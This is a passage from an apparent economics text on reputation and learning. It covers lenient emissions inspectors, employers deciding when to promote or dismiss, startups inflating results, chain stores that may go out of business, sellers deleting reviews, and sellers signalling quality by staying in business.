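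Hubbard examined 7,519 vehicles inspected at 29 firms in Fresno in late 1992 and traced about a third of them to an inspection two years earlier. Among owners who chose one of these firms both times, 72% of those whose cars had passed the first inspection returned to the same firm, compared with 56% of those whose cars had failed. Hubbard estimated that failing one more vehicle per month would eventually cost a firm about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit.

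These differences could have arisen for reasons other than reputation. For instance, drivers who often change garages might own dirtier cars. Hubbard checked this by looking at drivers who had recently arrived in Fresno, and found that their cars were no more likely to fail. Garages also didn't treat returning customers more harshly after a failure, as they might if both sides were following a simple scheme of rewards and punishments. The differences most likely arose because drivers were learning which garages were lenient.

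Garages responded to this pressure. Hubbard had earlier found that inspectors at private firms reduced the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%. This resembles the mechanic's temptation, since the inspectors avoid results that might drive customers away.

But drivers want their cars to pass, so an inspector who gives in to the temptation to be lenient helps the current customer. Drivers therefore have no reason to leave the market, and those who need a certificate can't leave anyway. The leniency harms the public, which breathes the extra pollution. Hubbard's study supports the premise that experts change their verdicts to keep customers, but it does not test whether customers abandon a market when those changes hurt them.

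## When a patient observer can stop the relationship for good

An employer with a new worker on probation can benefit later from what she learns about him, unlike a customer who buys only once. So it can be worth watching him for a while before she decides whether to promote him or let him go. But the worker knows she is watching, and he controls much of what she sees. Ekmekci and Maestri show that if both are patient, the employer learns very little from waiting that she can use.

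In the model, the employer decides each period whether to wait or take an irreversible step. If she waits, the worker chooses an action, and both then see a noisy signal whose distribution identifies the action. The worker is either normal or committed to a fixed action, and only he knows which. Both sides have the same discount factor. After the employer takes the step, each side receives a fixed payoff per period, and hers depends on the worker's type.

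The model has two versions. In a "screening game", the worker wants the step, which might be promotion or academic tenure. In a "contracting game", he fears the step, which might be a demotion or a less generous contract that the employer would impose if she knew how productive he was. The table combines the payoffs from Ekmekci and Maestri's two numerical examples, in which the committed type always works hard.

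| | Normal worker | Employer, if the worker is normal | Employer, if he is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer waits, high effort | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Employer waits, low effort | 1 | 0 | – |
| Employer promotes him | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Employer dismisses him | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The employer and the normal worker always disagree about the step. She would rather not promote him even if he never makes an effort, and would rather dismiss him even if he always makes one.

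### The reputation boundary

Let μ be the worker's reputation, the probability that he is committed, and suppose that he works hard whatever his type. Waiting then earns the employer 1 per period, and promoting him earns her 2μ − (1 − μ) on average. The two are equal when μ is 2/3. Ekmekci and Maestri call this belief a reputation boundary. She would promote him above it and wait below it.

Dismissing him earns her −μ + 2(1 − μ), which equals 1 when μ is 1/3. The boundary in the dismissal game is therefore 1/3, and she would dismiss him if μ were lower. If the employer thinks several committed types are possible, each type that a normal worker might want to imitate has its own boundary.

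### A long game with the outcome of a short one

The main result compares this long game with a simpler one. In the simpler game, the worker commits to a mixture of high and low effort. The employer sees the exact mixture, then either takes the step or waits forever. For almost all starting beliefs, the simpler game has only one equilibrium outcome. As the discount factor approaches 1, the payoffs in every Nash equilibrium of the long game converge to the payoffs in the simpler game, whatever the amount of noise.

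In the promotion game with a starting reputation of 40%, if every normal worker chose high effort, the employer's belief would stay at 40%, she would promote nobody, and their effort would be wasted. If no normal worker did, high effort would prove that a worker was committed and earn him immediate promotion, so normal workers would want to imitate it. In equilibrium, a normal worker chooses high effort with probability 1/3. High effort is then three times as likely from a committed worker, so seeing it raises the odds of commitment from 2:3 to 2:1, the boundary at which the employer is indifferent between promoting and not promoting. She promotes a worker who chose high effort with probability 1/2, which gives a normal worker an average payoff of 1 from high effort, the same as from low effort.

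In the long game, the employer eventually promotes every worker who keeps working hard, but the delay halves the value of promotion to the worker. If she promoted workers on a fixed date, the delay would be about 69 periods with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 690 with a discount factor of 0.999.

The employer earns 0.6 on average, because 60% of her workers work hard. If they kept behaving the same way, she would earn the same without ever promoting anyone. Ekmekci and Maestri (2022) therefore conclude in *Wait or act now?*, the published version of the paper, that the principal gains nothing from the information she obtains. The prospect of promotion still helps her, because without it normal workers would never work hard and she would earn only 0.4.

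A worker whose reputation starts above 2/3 gets his promotion almost at once, whatever his type. In the dismissal game, a worker who starts below 1/3 loses his job almost at once. A normal worker who starts above 1/3 imitates the committed type nearly all the time, and the employer waits so long to dismiss him that both sides earn about as much as if she never did.

A worker with a starting reputation of 30% therefore gets the worst possible payoff in the dismissal game, however patient he is. In the original reputation theorem, any positive probability of commitment was enough for a sufficiently patient firm. The results differ because customers in the product-choice game want high effort and don't mind which type of firm supplies it, but this employer earns 2 by dismissing a normal worker and at most 1 by keeping him. The employer would therefore dismiss a normal worker even if he were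 guaranteed to work hard.

Ekmekci and Maestri check this by lowering the employer's payoff from dismissing a normal worker from 2 to 0.5, so that she now prefers to keep a normal worker who works hard. A patient worker with any positive reputation can then secure nearly the payoff from working hard for ever. A patient employer won't dismiss him until she is almost certain that he is normal, because she loses less by watching him for longer than by dismissing a committed worker. If he always works hard, she is very unlikely to become that certain. The reputation argument can therefore hold even when the observer can end the relationship. It holds in this example because the observer is patient and cares more about conduct than about type.

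### Why learning happens at the start

In the promotion game, a normal worker either reveals himself at the start or works hard until the employer promotes him. Suppose instead that he planned to work hard for a year and might then give up. Giving up reveals his type and earns him 1 per period from then on. If he is willing to give up after a year, continuing must be worth no more than 1 per period at that point. His year of effort at a payoff of 0 has therefore gained him nothing, and he would have done better to make no effort from the beginning.

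In the dismissal game, a normal worker who reveals his type loses his job, so at the start he chooses a type to imitate and keeps imitating it. This is exactly true only if the employer can see his effort. With noisy signals, he never reveals his type completely, but the employer's belief still settles within a time that is negligible to patient players.

In the promotion example, her belief soon moves from 40% to either nearly 0 or about 67%. It falls to nearly 0 for two-thirds of normal workers. She cannot tell the rest from committed workers, however long she waits. If continued effort could raise a worker's reputation well above 67%, it would bring prompt promotion, and imitating the committed type would be worth more than giving up. All normal workers would then imitate, and she would learn nothing from their records. Her belief could not rise, and because it has no predictable drift,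 it could not fall either.

### Which workers the employer stops in the end

Payoffs in the patient limit hardly depend on the distant future, but someone studying personnel records might still want to know how many workers of each type eventually get promoted or lose their jobs. Ekmekci and Maestri calculate these numbers from the boundary.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 workers in the promotion game are committed. The employer eventually promotes all 40. She can't keep hard workers waiting forever, because imitating a committed worker lowers a normal worker's payoff by 1 per period, and he continues only while he expects promotion reasonably soon. She promotes workers when her belief that they are committed is close to 2/3, so by Bayes' rule she promotes one normal worker for every two committed ones. She therefore promotes 20 of the 60 normal workers.

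In the dismissal game, the long-run outcome depends on whether there is noise. If the employer sees effort and the worker starts above the boundary, a normal worker can work hard forever, since a single lapse would lose him his job. If instead every signal is possible whatever he does, the employer eventually dismisses every normal worker, at any discount factor. Ekmekci and Maestri show this by adapting the argument by Cripps and colleagues that a normal player keeps revealing his type, so the employer's belief can't settle while the worker still has a job and a reputation to lose.

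The worker is dismissed before his type is known for certain. When the players are patient, this happens when the belief is close to 1/3. The belief approaches that boundary very slowly, because a normal worker's payoff drops from about 0 just above it to about −1 just below it. If one signal could move the belief far, he would have an overwhelming reason to work hard, and the signal would then contain no information about his type.

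Suppose that 60 out of 100 workers are committed. All 40 normal workers eventually lose their jobs. At a belief of 1/3 there is one committed worker for every two normal ones, so 20 committed workers lose theirs too. In general, the chance that the employer eventually dismisses a committed worker is

[(1 − μ)/μ] × [μ\*/(1 − μ\*)],

where μ is his starting reputation and μ\* is the boundary. It is one in three for a starting reputation of 60%, about 5.6% for 90% and 0.5% for 99%.

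The same reasoning showed earlier that if customers start out 90% sure that a firm is hard-working, and it is, the chance that they ever abandon it is at most one in nine. Those customers leave at even odds, but this employer keeps the worker until the odds are 2 to 1 against, which halves the figure to one in 18. That figure is an exact limit rather than a ceiling, because she dismisses every normal worker and her belief does not jump past the boundary.

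Greater patience also delays dismissal, which it did not do when customers left after a fixed surplus of bad reviews. A more patient normal worker imitates the committed type more closely, so the employer reacts less to each bad signal. A committed worker with a starting reputation of 60% still has a one-in-three chance of losing his job through bad luck, but dismissal comes so late that it barely affects his discounted payoff.

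### When the employer can promote or dismiss

Academic departments and many firms can either dismiss a worker or promote them. With the payoffs in the table, the employer would dismiss a hard worker whose reputation was below 1/3, promote one whose reputation was above 2/3, and keep waiting if it was in between. Ekmekci and Maestri find that patient players behave as if the employer followed this rule from the start and every worker worked hard. Screening does not work because the employer treats both types alike.

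The threat of dismissal stops normal workers from revealing themselves. If the employer could only promote and workers started with a reputation of 50%, half of the normal workers would reveal themselves almost immediately. Once she can also dismiss them, they all imitate the committed type. She is still better off, earning 1 per period instead of 0.75, because everyone works hard.

Over a very long time, noisy signals partly separate the types. If the employer's belief that a worker is committed starts at 1/2, it is equally likely to reach 1/3 or 2/3 first. By Bayes' rule, she eventually promotes two-thirds of committed workers and one-third of normal ones, and dismisses the rest. But she is indifferent between acting and waiting at both boundaries, so these decisions add nothing to her payoff.

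### Inflated results before the end

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem in continuous time and describes what happens at every level of patience. The main example is an investor who funds a startup. A good startup's reported results grow at a steady average rate, obscured by random noise. A bad one's results do not grow on average, but its managers can pay to inflate them. A ride-hailing company, for instance, might use promotions to raise its user numbers. The investor cares only whether the startup is good, and she can withdraw her money only when an opportunity arises, such as a board meeting.

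In the model's unique Markov equilibrium, the investor withdraws if the probability that the startup is bad is above a cutoff. Impatient managers of a bad startup never inflate its results. Patient managers inflate them when suspicion is intermediate, and most heavily at the cutoff. They don't inflate results when suspicion is low, because their funding is safe, or when it is very high, because they have little hope of recovery. In the paper's numerical example, the cutoff is about 57%, and patient managers inflate results when this probability is between about 20% and 63%.

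A slight change in the investor's suspicion matters most at the cutoff. If reports were informative there, managers would have too strong a reason to inflate them. In equilibrium, managers inflate reports so heavily that the investor discounts good ones, which reduces the benefit of inflating until managers would have no net gain from inflating more.

This can make results look best just before the investor withdraws. If *p* is the probability that the startup is bad and *a* is how fully a bad one imitates a good one, average reported growth is a fraction

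1 − p + pa

of a good startup's. Suppose that suspicion rises from 40% to 50% while imitation rises from 20% to 50%. Average reported growth then goes up, from 68% of a good startup's to 75%, even though the startup is now more likely to be bad.

Ekmekci and colleagues cite the coffee chain Luckin, which reported a 470% rise in items sold for the third quarter of 2019. Its share price fell by 75% the following April, after it admitted fabricating sales data. They also cite the blood-testing company Theranos, which claimed annual revenues of $100 million in 2014 when the true figure was about $100,000. Both cases fit the model but do not test it, since the companies' collapse made the cases well known.

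More accurate reports can also leave the investor worse off. Suppose managers receive *u* per unit of time while they inflate results and *u* + *c* while they don't. If reports were almost perfectly accurate, a bad startup that did not inflate them would be exposed at once, and its managers would keep their higher payoff only until the investor's next chance to withdraw. With chances arriving at rate λ and a discount rate of *r*, this is worth *r*(*u* + *c*)/(*r* + λ). Inflating results for ever is worth *u*, which is more if

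λ > rc/u.

When this holds, managers imitate a good startup more fully as reports become more accurate. As the noise disappears, the investor's payoff falls to what she would get with no reports at all. She still learns something, but never enough to change her decision. Pure noise doesn't help her either, so she does best with an intermediate level of accuracy. She may also benefit from being slow to act. If λ is below *rc*/*u*, exposure is less of a threat, and very accurate reports reveal bad startups.

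If only the investor becomes very patient, she waits until she is almost certain and makes the right decision. If only the managers become very patient, or if both sides do at comparable rates, she learns nothing useful, as in Ekmekci and Maestri's result. Her difficulty is that she can't promise not to use what she learns against the startup.

Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that a binding deadline, a grace period or heavy fines for inflated results might help. In a related model where weak candidates drop out over time, Honryo (2026), in *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, finds that a deadline without commitment makes the evaluator worse off.

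### When a bad type cannot fully imitate a good one

A bad startup in this model can produce the same reports as a good one if its managers pay enough. *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024) studies what happens when full imitation is impossible. Its main example is a monopolist who knows whether demand is strong or weak. A potential rival, who wants to enter only if demand is strong, watches the market price, which also depends on chance. She decides when to enter or to give up and take another opportunity. Both kinds of monopolist choose output strategically, producing more than would maximize their current profit in order to lower the price, because a low price suggests weak demand.

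In one of their numerical examples, the average price is 100(1 − *a*/20) if demand is strong and 70(1 − *a*/20) if it is weak, where *a* is output, which can't exceed 7. A monopolist with weak demand who ignored the threat of entry would produce about 4.1 and face an average price of about 56. With strong demand, the average price is still 65 at full capacity. A monopolist with strong demand therefore can't make the market look weak, even if one with weak demand does nothing to stand out. If both produce at capacity, the average prices are 65 and 45.5, about as far apart as if neither had tried to deter entry.

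When the rival and the monopolist both become very patient at comparable rates, both kinds of monopolist produce at capacity, and the rival still learns which kind she faces. She waits until she is almost certain and loses almost nothing by waiting. The opposite happens to the startup's investor. Outside news about the monopolist's type had a similar effect in the chain-store game. A patient observer can outwait a patient imitator only if the imitator cannot remove every difference between the types.

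Cetemen and Margaria also apply their model to promotion. An employer sees a noisy count of customer complaints, and effort reduces complaints more if the worker is able. Because both types want promotion, both work harder than their current pay justifies. If the maximum effort is not too high, this extra work makes the complaint record more informative, so the employer demands stronger evidence before promoting anyone. She always promotes an able worker eventually, but a less able one now has a smaller chance of promotion. A patient worker who did not yet know his ability would therefore expect to do better if neither type could work harder than current pay justified.

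## When the players' actions can end the game

The employer decides when to end the relationship, but in Luo's model, mentioned earlier, ordinary choices can end the game without anyone deciding to stop it. Everyone in this model sees the long-lived player's actions perfectly, so if reputation fails, exit must be the cause.

### A chain store that can go out of business

Luo's main example is a chain-store game with an endless line of entrants and an incumbent that may not survive. The payoffs in the table are Luo's. Luo doesn't specify the survival chances, so the figures in the last column are illustrative.

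| Outcome | Incumbent's payoff if it survives | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's chance of surviving the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 2 | 0 | 90% |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | 0 | −1 | 1% |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates it | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The incumbent receives a period's payoff only if it survives that period. If *f*ₜ is its chance of surviving period *t* and *v*ₜ its payoff, its expected total is

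f₀v₀ + f₀f₁v₁ + f₀f₁f₂v₂ + …

If *f* and *v* are the same in every period, this comes to *fv*/(1 − *f*). An incumbent that could commit to fighting would keep everyone out and earn its Stackelberg payoff of 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18, while one that accommodated every entrant would earn about 0.01.

The formula has no discount factor because Luo's incumbent is perfectly patient, meaning it cares equally about every period it plays. A discounted average would be uninformative because the game is certain to end eventually. As δ approaches 1, almost all the weight falls on periods after the end, so the average approaches 0 whatever the incumbent does.

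### Why patience is not enough

Future payoffs count for less when the game might end. A firm with a 40% chance of surviving each period weights next period's payoff by at most 0.4, however patient it is. In the product-choice game with visible effort, the threat of permanent distrust keeps a firm working only if that weight is at least 0.5.

Exit can also leave too little time to convince anyone. In the earlier example, a firm with a 5% risk of closing in each period of distrust had about a 74% chance of surviving six such periods. If the risk is 50%, the chance falls to 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

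### Four results

Luo compares games with and without doubt about the long-lived player's type. In each case, he considers all equilibria and then only Markov equilibria, in which players act the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the type. The table adds the payoffs from the chain-store example.

| | All equilibria | Markov equilibria only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows that the player is normal | Anything from the worst single-round outcome, repeated, to the Stackelberg payoff (0.01 to 18) | A single-round outcome, repeated (0.01) |
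| The player may be committed | Sometimes close to zero (0.19 in one equilibrium) | The Stackelberg payoff (18) |

The Stackelberg payoff is available only if the player has enough reason to protect its reputation. Let *V*_S be the Stackelberg payoff and *V*_N the highest payoff from repeating a single-round equilibrium. Let *f*_S and *v*_S be the chance of survival and the current payoff if the player takes the Stackelberg action, and *f*_D and *v*_D the same quantities if it takes the action that is best for a single round. For the Markov result with doubt about types, Luo requires that

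f_S(v_S + V_S) > f_D(v_D + V_N).

In the chain-store game, this means that fighting and keeping a reputation must be worth more than accommodating once and facing entry from then on. The condition must hold for every response that opponents might reasonably make while they are unsure which of the two actions to expect, so it must hold when an entrant has already come in. In the example, fighting is then worth 0.01 × (0 + 18) = 0.18, and accommodating is worth 0.01 × (1 + 0.01), or about 0.01.

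The incumbent earns 18 in every Markov equilibrium because an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. So if the incumbent's reputation is above one half, entrants stay out whatever a normal incumbent would do.

If an entrant comes in when the incumbent's reputation is between a quarter and a half, the entrant must think the chance of a fight is at most one half. By Bayes' rule, a fight would then at least double the incumbent's reputation and keep out all later entrants. Accommodating would prove that the incumbent is normal. In a Markov equilibrium, nothing it did after that could change how entrants behave, so they would all come in and it would accommodate them. A normal incumbent therefore compares 0.18 with 0.01 and is certain to fight. The entrant should have foreseen this and stayed out.

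The same argument applies to reputations between an eighth and a quarter, and so on down to any reputation above zero. Entrants stay out from the first market onwards, so the incumbent never has to go through a period of distrust. It keeps its initial reputation, and nobody learns its type.

Luo shows that if the condition fails and some further assumptions hold, some Markov equilibrium gives the player less than the Stackelberg payoff when the chance of a committed type is small. The chain-store game satisfies these further assumptions.

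### How reputation can fail without the restriction

The incumbent can do much worse if entrants may respond to its record in other ways. Suppose its initial reputation is low, the first entrant comes in, and a normal incumbent accommodates it. If the incumbent survives, later entrants stay out whether it fought or accommodated the first one. They stay out as long as it would fight anyone who came in. If it ever accommodates again, all later entrants come in.

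In the first market, accommodating is worth 0.01 × (1 + 18) = 0.19 and fighting is worth 0.01 × 18 = 0.18. A normal incumbent therefore accommodates, as the first entrant expected. Its total payoff is 0.19, well below its Stackelberg payoff of 18, because it has only a 1% chance of reaching the good years. If its chance of surviving entry were one in a million, whether it fought or not, its payoff would fall to 0.000019, but its Stackelberg payoff would still be 18.

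The incumbent has no reason to fight, because later entrants will forgive it and fighting doesn't improve its chance of survival. Luo uses the same construction to prove a general theorem that survival chances can be chosen to make the lowest payoff arbitrarily close to zero while the Stackelberg payoff is arbitrarily high.

The construction works only if fighting does little to help the incumbent survive. If the chance of surviving accommodation stays at 1% and the chance of surviving a fight is above about 1.06%, fighting is worth more than 0.19, the most that accommodating could bring. A normal incumbent then fights even if later entrants would forgive it for accommodating, so the doubling argument no longer needs the Markov restriction, and the incumbent earns 18 in every equilibrium. The restriction matters only when the chance of surviving a fight is between about 0.06% and 1.06%. Below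 that range, a normal incumbent would rather accommodate even if it expected entry ever after.

The October 2025 version of Luo's paper wrongly says that the low-payoff equilibrium exists when the chance of surviving a fight is fixed and the chance of surviving accommodation shrinks towards zero. For example, if those chances are 1% and 0.01%, fighting is worth 0.18 and accommodating at most 0.0019, so a normal incumbent would fight. The mistake doesn't affect the general theorem, because in its construction the chance of surviving a period of distrust is the same whatever the long-lived player does. Luo revised the paper in a draft dated September 2026.

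### Is the Markov restriction reasonable?

Luo cites two results in favour of Markov equilibria. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) studied games between long-lived and short-lived players with limited memory, and found that only Markov equilibria survive when each player's payoffs have small private disturbances. Faingold and Sannikov's continuous-time game has a unique equilibrium, which is Markov. Neither result covers Luo's own model, in which opponents see the whole record and play occurs in separate periods without noise. Luo also defends restricting attention to Markov equilibria as a minimal way to get a definite prediction about payoffs.

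The restriction excludes some odd behaviour. In the low-payoff equilibrium, entrants come in before the incumbent has done anything, then stay away after it has shown that it is normal. Luo calls such equilibria potentially pathological. But forgiving a first lapse is not always strange, and the purchase game's bad equilibrium relied on similar forgiveness.

The restriction also rules out ordinary threats. Suppose everyone knows that the incumbent is normal. Without the restriction, it could still fight every entrant, because giving in once would bring entry forever, and it would earn 18. In a Markov equilibrium this is impossible. Beliefs about its type never change, so later entrants cannot react to what it does, and it earns 0.01. But if entrants believe there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that it is committed, its Markov payoff rises to 18.

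The jump occurs because, under the restriction, an incumbent that accommodates once can never regain its reputation. Any doubt about the incumbent's type gives it a reputation to lose. Luo's positive result is therefore convincing for markets where a single lapse permanently destroys an incumbent's credibility, but the model assumes that the loss is permanent and does not explain why.

The result also depends on perfect monitoring and a single commitment type. Luo notes that the usual law-of-large-numbers reasoning does not apply when signals are noisy and exit is endogenous, and leaves that case open.

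### Regimes facing revolt

Luo applies the same theory to a government that must deter revolts. In each period, the regime's strength varies randomly around an average, and each person can only estimate it. A revolt succeeds if the share of people who join is at least as large as the regime's strength. Joining a successful revolt is worth 1, joining a failed one brings a punishment *c*, and staying home is worth 0. A regime that survives gets 1 minus the cost of punishing.

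When people's estimates are very accurate, they revolt if the regime's strength is below

1/(1 + c).

Someone whose estimate is at this threshold can't tell whether most other people's estimates are higher or lower, and so considers every turnout equally likely. If the regime's strength is *s*, the revolt then succeeds with probability 1 − *s*, and joining is worth (1 − *s*) − *sc*, which is zero at the threshold. The threshold is one half when the punishment *c* is 1, and one quarter when it is 3.

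The regime can punish people only after a revolt has failed. Punishing them lowers its immediate payoff, so a normal regime would prefer not to. If everyone knew the regime was normal, then in a Markov equilibrium they would expect no punishment and nearly always revolt.

Suppose instead that people think it may be committed to its Stackelberg punishment. If its average strength is above the corresponding threshold and both its strength and people's estimates vary little, it always punishes in the unique Markov equilibrium and is very likely to survive each period. If its average strength is below the threshold, it almost certainly falls in the first period.

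One regime can therefore survive while another of nearly equal strength falls. Suppose a punishment of *c* reduces the regime's own payoff by *c*/3, so a punishment above 3 loses the regime more than it gains from surviving a period. A regime with an average strength of 0.26 can use a punishment of 2.9, which lowers the threshold to just under 0.26. A regime with an average strength of 0.24 would need a punishment of about 3.2, which is above the limit of 3, so it falls. Luo suggests that this could explain why regimes that look alike differ in how harshly they punish and how long they last, but does not test the idea with data. Luo also finds that if harsher punishment improves survival, a more patient regime will commit to punishments at least as harsh as those of a less patient one.

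These predictions depend on the Markov restriction. Because punishment comes after the revolt, punishing can't affect whether the regime survives that period. This is the situation in which the low-payoff equilibrium exists. People may revolt in the first period and, if the regime survives, fear it from then on whether or not it punished anyone. A normal regime then has no reason to punish in the first period, and it earns only a small fraction of its Stackelberg payoff.

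### When players can edit their records

In the standard model, a fixed chance that the game will end has the same effect as extra impatience. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) shows that this equivalence fails when a seller can delete bad results from its record. Customers in this model always buy something, either a large or a small quantity, so they never cut off the evidence by staying away. An honest seller always supplies good products and never deletes anything. An opportunistic seller can supply bad products and delete the result, perhaps by offering a customer a gift card to remove a review. Customers see the remaining record but not how long the seller has been in business.

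If deletion costs less than supplying good products, a seller with a long enough expected life earns almost nothing in every equilibrium.

For example, suppose the seller earns 1 from a large sale of good products and 2 from a large sale of bad ones, and deletion costs 0.5. Half of all sellers are honest, and customers buy a large quantity only if they think good products are at least as likely as bad ones. The seller has a discount factor of 0.95, not counting the risk of exit, and stays in business for 1,000 periods on average.

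An opportunistic seller can always keep its current standing by supplying bad products and deleting the result, so it will supply good products only if a longer record noticeably improves its prospects. Because those prospects have an upper limit, Pei's formula implies that a seller who began by hiding bad results would accumulate at most about 78 good results.

But sellers who keep deleting results can have short records for a long time, so a customer who sees a short record suspects an old opportunist rather than a young honest seller. With sellers this long-lived, a record becomes convincing so slowly that customers would trust new sellers only if opportunists had to accumulate at least about 333 good results, which contradicts the limit of 78.

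For opportunistic sellers, openly supplying bad products must therefore be at least as profitable as hiding bad results from the start, even though it reveals their type and ends customers' trust. In the example, this limits their payoff to about 0.027, compared with 1 from a credible commitment to good products. Honest sellers with the same costs earn no more. Customers as a group do about as well as if they knew each seller's type.

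Luo's incumbent may not live long enough to benefit from its reputation. In Pei's model, by contrast, the seller suffers because sellers live so long. But if sellers' patience grows much faster than their lifespans, and honest sellers are common enough, some equilibria give opportunistic sellers a high payoff.

Pei notes that in one study, 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, although the share of buyers who complained to customer service was much larger than the remaining 0.7%. This fits a model in which sellers remove bad reviews, but dissatisfied buyers who leave without writing a review would produce the same pattern.

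Long lives can undermine cooperation even when everyone's type is known. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies large populations in which players meet a new partner each period and leave at a fixed rate. If players can delete signals from their records, they can always keep their current standing, so each act of cooperation must improve their prospects by some minimum amount. This limits how many times they cooperate over a lifetime. As lifespans grow, the periods in which they cooperate become a negligible share, and players almost never cooperate. Players with very short lives don't cooperate either, because they have too little time left to benefit from a good record. Some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans, if signals are accurate enough and a player gains more from defecting when the partner cooperates than when the partner defects.

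## When the seller decides whether to leave

Sellers in Pei's model leave at a fixed rate, whatever their records. In practice, many sellers close because business is bad, so customers can learn something from the fact that a seller has stayed open. A seller who knows her product is good has more reason to stay open after poor results than one who knows hers is bad.

### Why a good seller never quits

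Bar-Isaac (2001), in *Self-Confidence and Survival*, built a model on this difference and published a later version as *Reputation and Survival*. A monopolist can sell one unit per period, which costs her *c* to produce. Customers value a good result at 1 and a bad one at 0. The chance of a good result is *g* if her product is good and *b* if it is bad, where *g* is greater than *c* and *c* is greater than *b*. Her reputation μ is the probability that the product is good. At least two customers bid for each unit, so they pay its expected value,

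μg + (1 − μ)b.

Everyone then sees the result. The seller can't improve her product. Her only decision is whether to go on selling.

Distrustful customers bought nothing in the purchase game, but here they buy at a lower price. A seller with a poor reputation can therefore still produce new evidence if she is willing to sell at a loss. If *g* is 2/3, *b* is 1/3 and *c* is 1/2, she breaks even at a reputation of 50% and loses money on each sale when her reputation is lower.

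Both types get the same price today, but a good seller expects better results and therefore higher prices later. So if a bad seller is willing to continue, a good one is even more willing.

A bad seller can't plan to stay whatever happens, because a long run of bad results would push the price too low for future sales to make up the loss. But she can't be certain to quit at low reputations either. If she were, any seller who stayed would prove that her product was good and could charge 2/3 forever, earning a profit of 1/6 per sale. A bad seller would then want to stay too.

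In Bar-Isaac's equilibrium, a bad seller with a low reputation quits with some probability, which makes staying worth zero to her. A good seller always stays. This holds at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so she needn't be especially patient.

### How staying open raises a reputation

There is a reputation μ\* at which a bad seller is indifferent between staying and quitting, even if customers learn nothing from her decision. Above μ\*, both types stay. Below it, a bad seller stays with probability

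[μ/(1 − μ)] × [(1 − μ\*)/μ\*].

In the example, μ\* is about 40% if δ is 0.9. Suppose a seller with a reputation of 50% gets a bad result. The probability that her product is good falls to 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. By the formula, a bad seller then stays open with a probability of about 3/4, and a good one is certain to stay. Customers who find her still open multiply the odds by 1 ÷ 3/4, which gives 2 to 3, or 40%. Staying open therefore raises her reputation by nearly seven percentage points before she makes another sale.

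If the next result is also bad, her reputation drops to 25%. Half of bad sellers would quit at that point, so staying open doubles the odds that she is good and brings her reputation back to 40%. A good seller's reputation therefore never stays below 40%, and she never loses more than about 0.03 on a sale. A bad seller at 40% makes six more sales on average before she quits.

Because the good seller stays, signals keep arriving, which restores the third premise of the law-of-large-numbers argument. Bad luck can't end her record, so her good results eventually outweigh it. According to *Dynamic signaling* (2022), a bad seller's reputation in the model keeps falling below the threshold until she reveals herself by quitting, while a good seller's continuing results eventually identify her as good.

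The model has other equilibria, including one with no trade, in which customers believe that even a good seller would always stop. Bar-Isaac defends the equilibrium with trade by supposing that the seller sometimes has no opportunity to quit, and that customers can't tell whether she stayed by choice. As the chance that she has no opportunity to quit shrinks to zero, every equilibrium converges to the one described here, provided that a better past record never makes customers think worse of a seller who stays.

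A tax on sales could strengthen the signal. It makes staying less attractive to both types, but only bad sellers quit more often as a result. In the example, as the tax rate approaches 25%, almost no bad sellers remain and good ones earn almost nothing.

### Sellers who are unsure or short of money

A seller who knows no more about her product than her customers do can't reassure them by staying in the market. She weighs today's loss against the chance that further results will show the product to be good, and she stops selling when her reputation falls low enough. Bar-Isaac compares her to a gambler who tries an unfamiliar slot machine and abandons it before finding out that it pays well.

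With δ at 0.9, such a seller stops when her reputation falls below about 26%. If she starts at 50%, this happens once bad results outnumber good ones by two. The earlier formula for a surplus that falls by *k* gives a good seller a 25% chance of ever reaching that point. With δ at 0.99, she continues until the deficit is five, and the chance falls to about 3%. Patience made no difference to this risk when customers left at a fixed deficit, but here the seller bears the losses herself, and a patient seller will accept more of them.

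A good seller may also know her quality but be unable to afford the losses. If both types must close as soon as the price falls below cost, and customers know this, then customers learn nothing about quality from a seller's staying open. A good seller who starts with a 50% reputation must close once bad results outnumber good ones by one, so she has an even chance of eventually closing, however patient she is. Savings or credit would lower the risk.

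| The seller's situation | Deficit of good results at which a good seller closes | Chance that she ever closes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows her quality and can afford losses | None | 0% |
| Doesn't know her quality, δ = 0.99 | 5 | 3% |
| Doesn't know her quality, δ = 0.9 | 2 | 25% |
| Knows her quality but can't sell below cost | 1 | 50% |

Many sellers fall between the first two cases because they have only a hint about their quality. In Bar-Isaac's equilibrium, a seller with an encouraging private hint keeps selling for exactly as long as she would if customers had seen it too. Sellers with discouraging hints leave earlier, so by staying she convinces customers that her hint was encouraging before she would want to stop. A good seller may still leave, because her hint may be wrong or too weak to outweigh a long run of bad results.

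Persistence isn't always a good sign when someone can abandon a project and keep their career. Ishida and Suen (2024), in *Signaling Vision*, study people who choose when to give up on an uncertain project. Able people notice bad news and quit. Less able people see no news, but sometimes quit to look as though they had seen some. People who quit very early or very late can have better reputations than those who quit when it best suits less able people to quit.

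### Whether a failing firm keeps investing

Bar-Isaac's seller can't change her product, but Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn let a firm invest in quality. Quality stays the same until a change in technology makes the product obsolete. The new product is good if the firm is investing at that moment and bad otherwise. Customers learn about quality from breakthroughs, such as an enthusiastic newspaper review, which only a good product can produce. Each breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to 100%. When investment is cheap and technology changes slowly, the firm's reputation declines between breakthroughs, and the firm closes if the next one takes too long to come.

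The earlier result that a firm stops investing as it nears closure applies only if the firm is unsure of its own quality. A firm that knows its quality keeps investing up to the point where a bad firm would close. As in Bar-Isaac's model, good firms never close, and enough bad firms close to stop the survivors' reputation from falling further.

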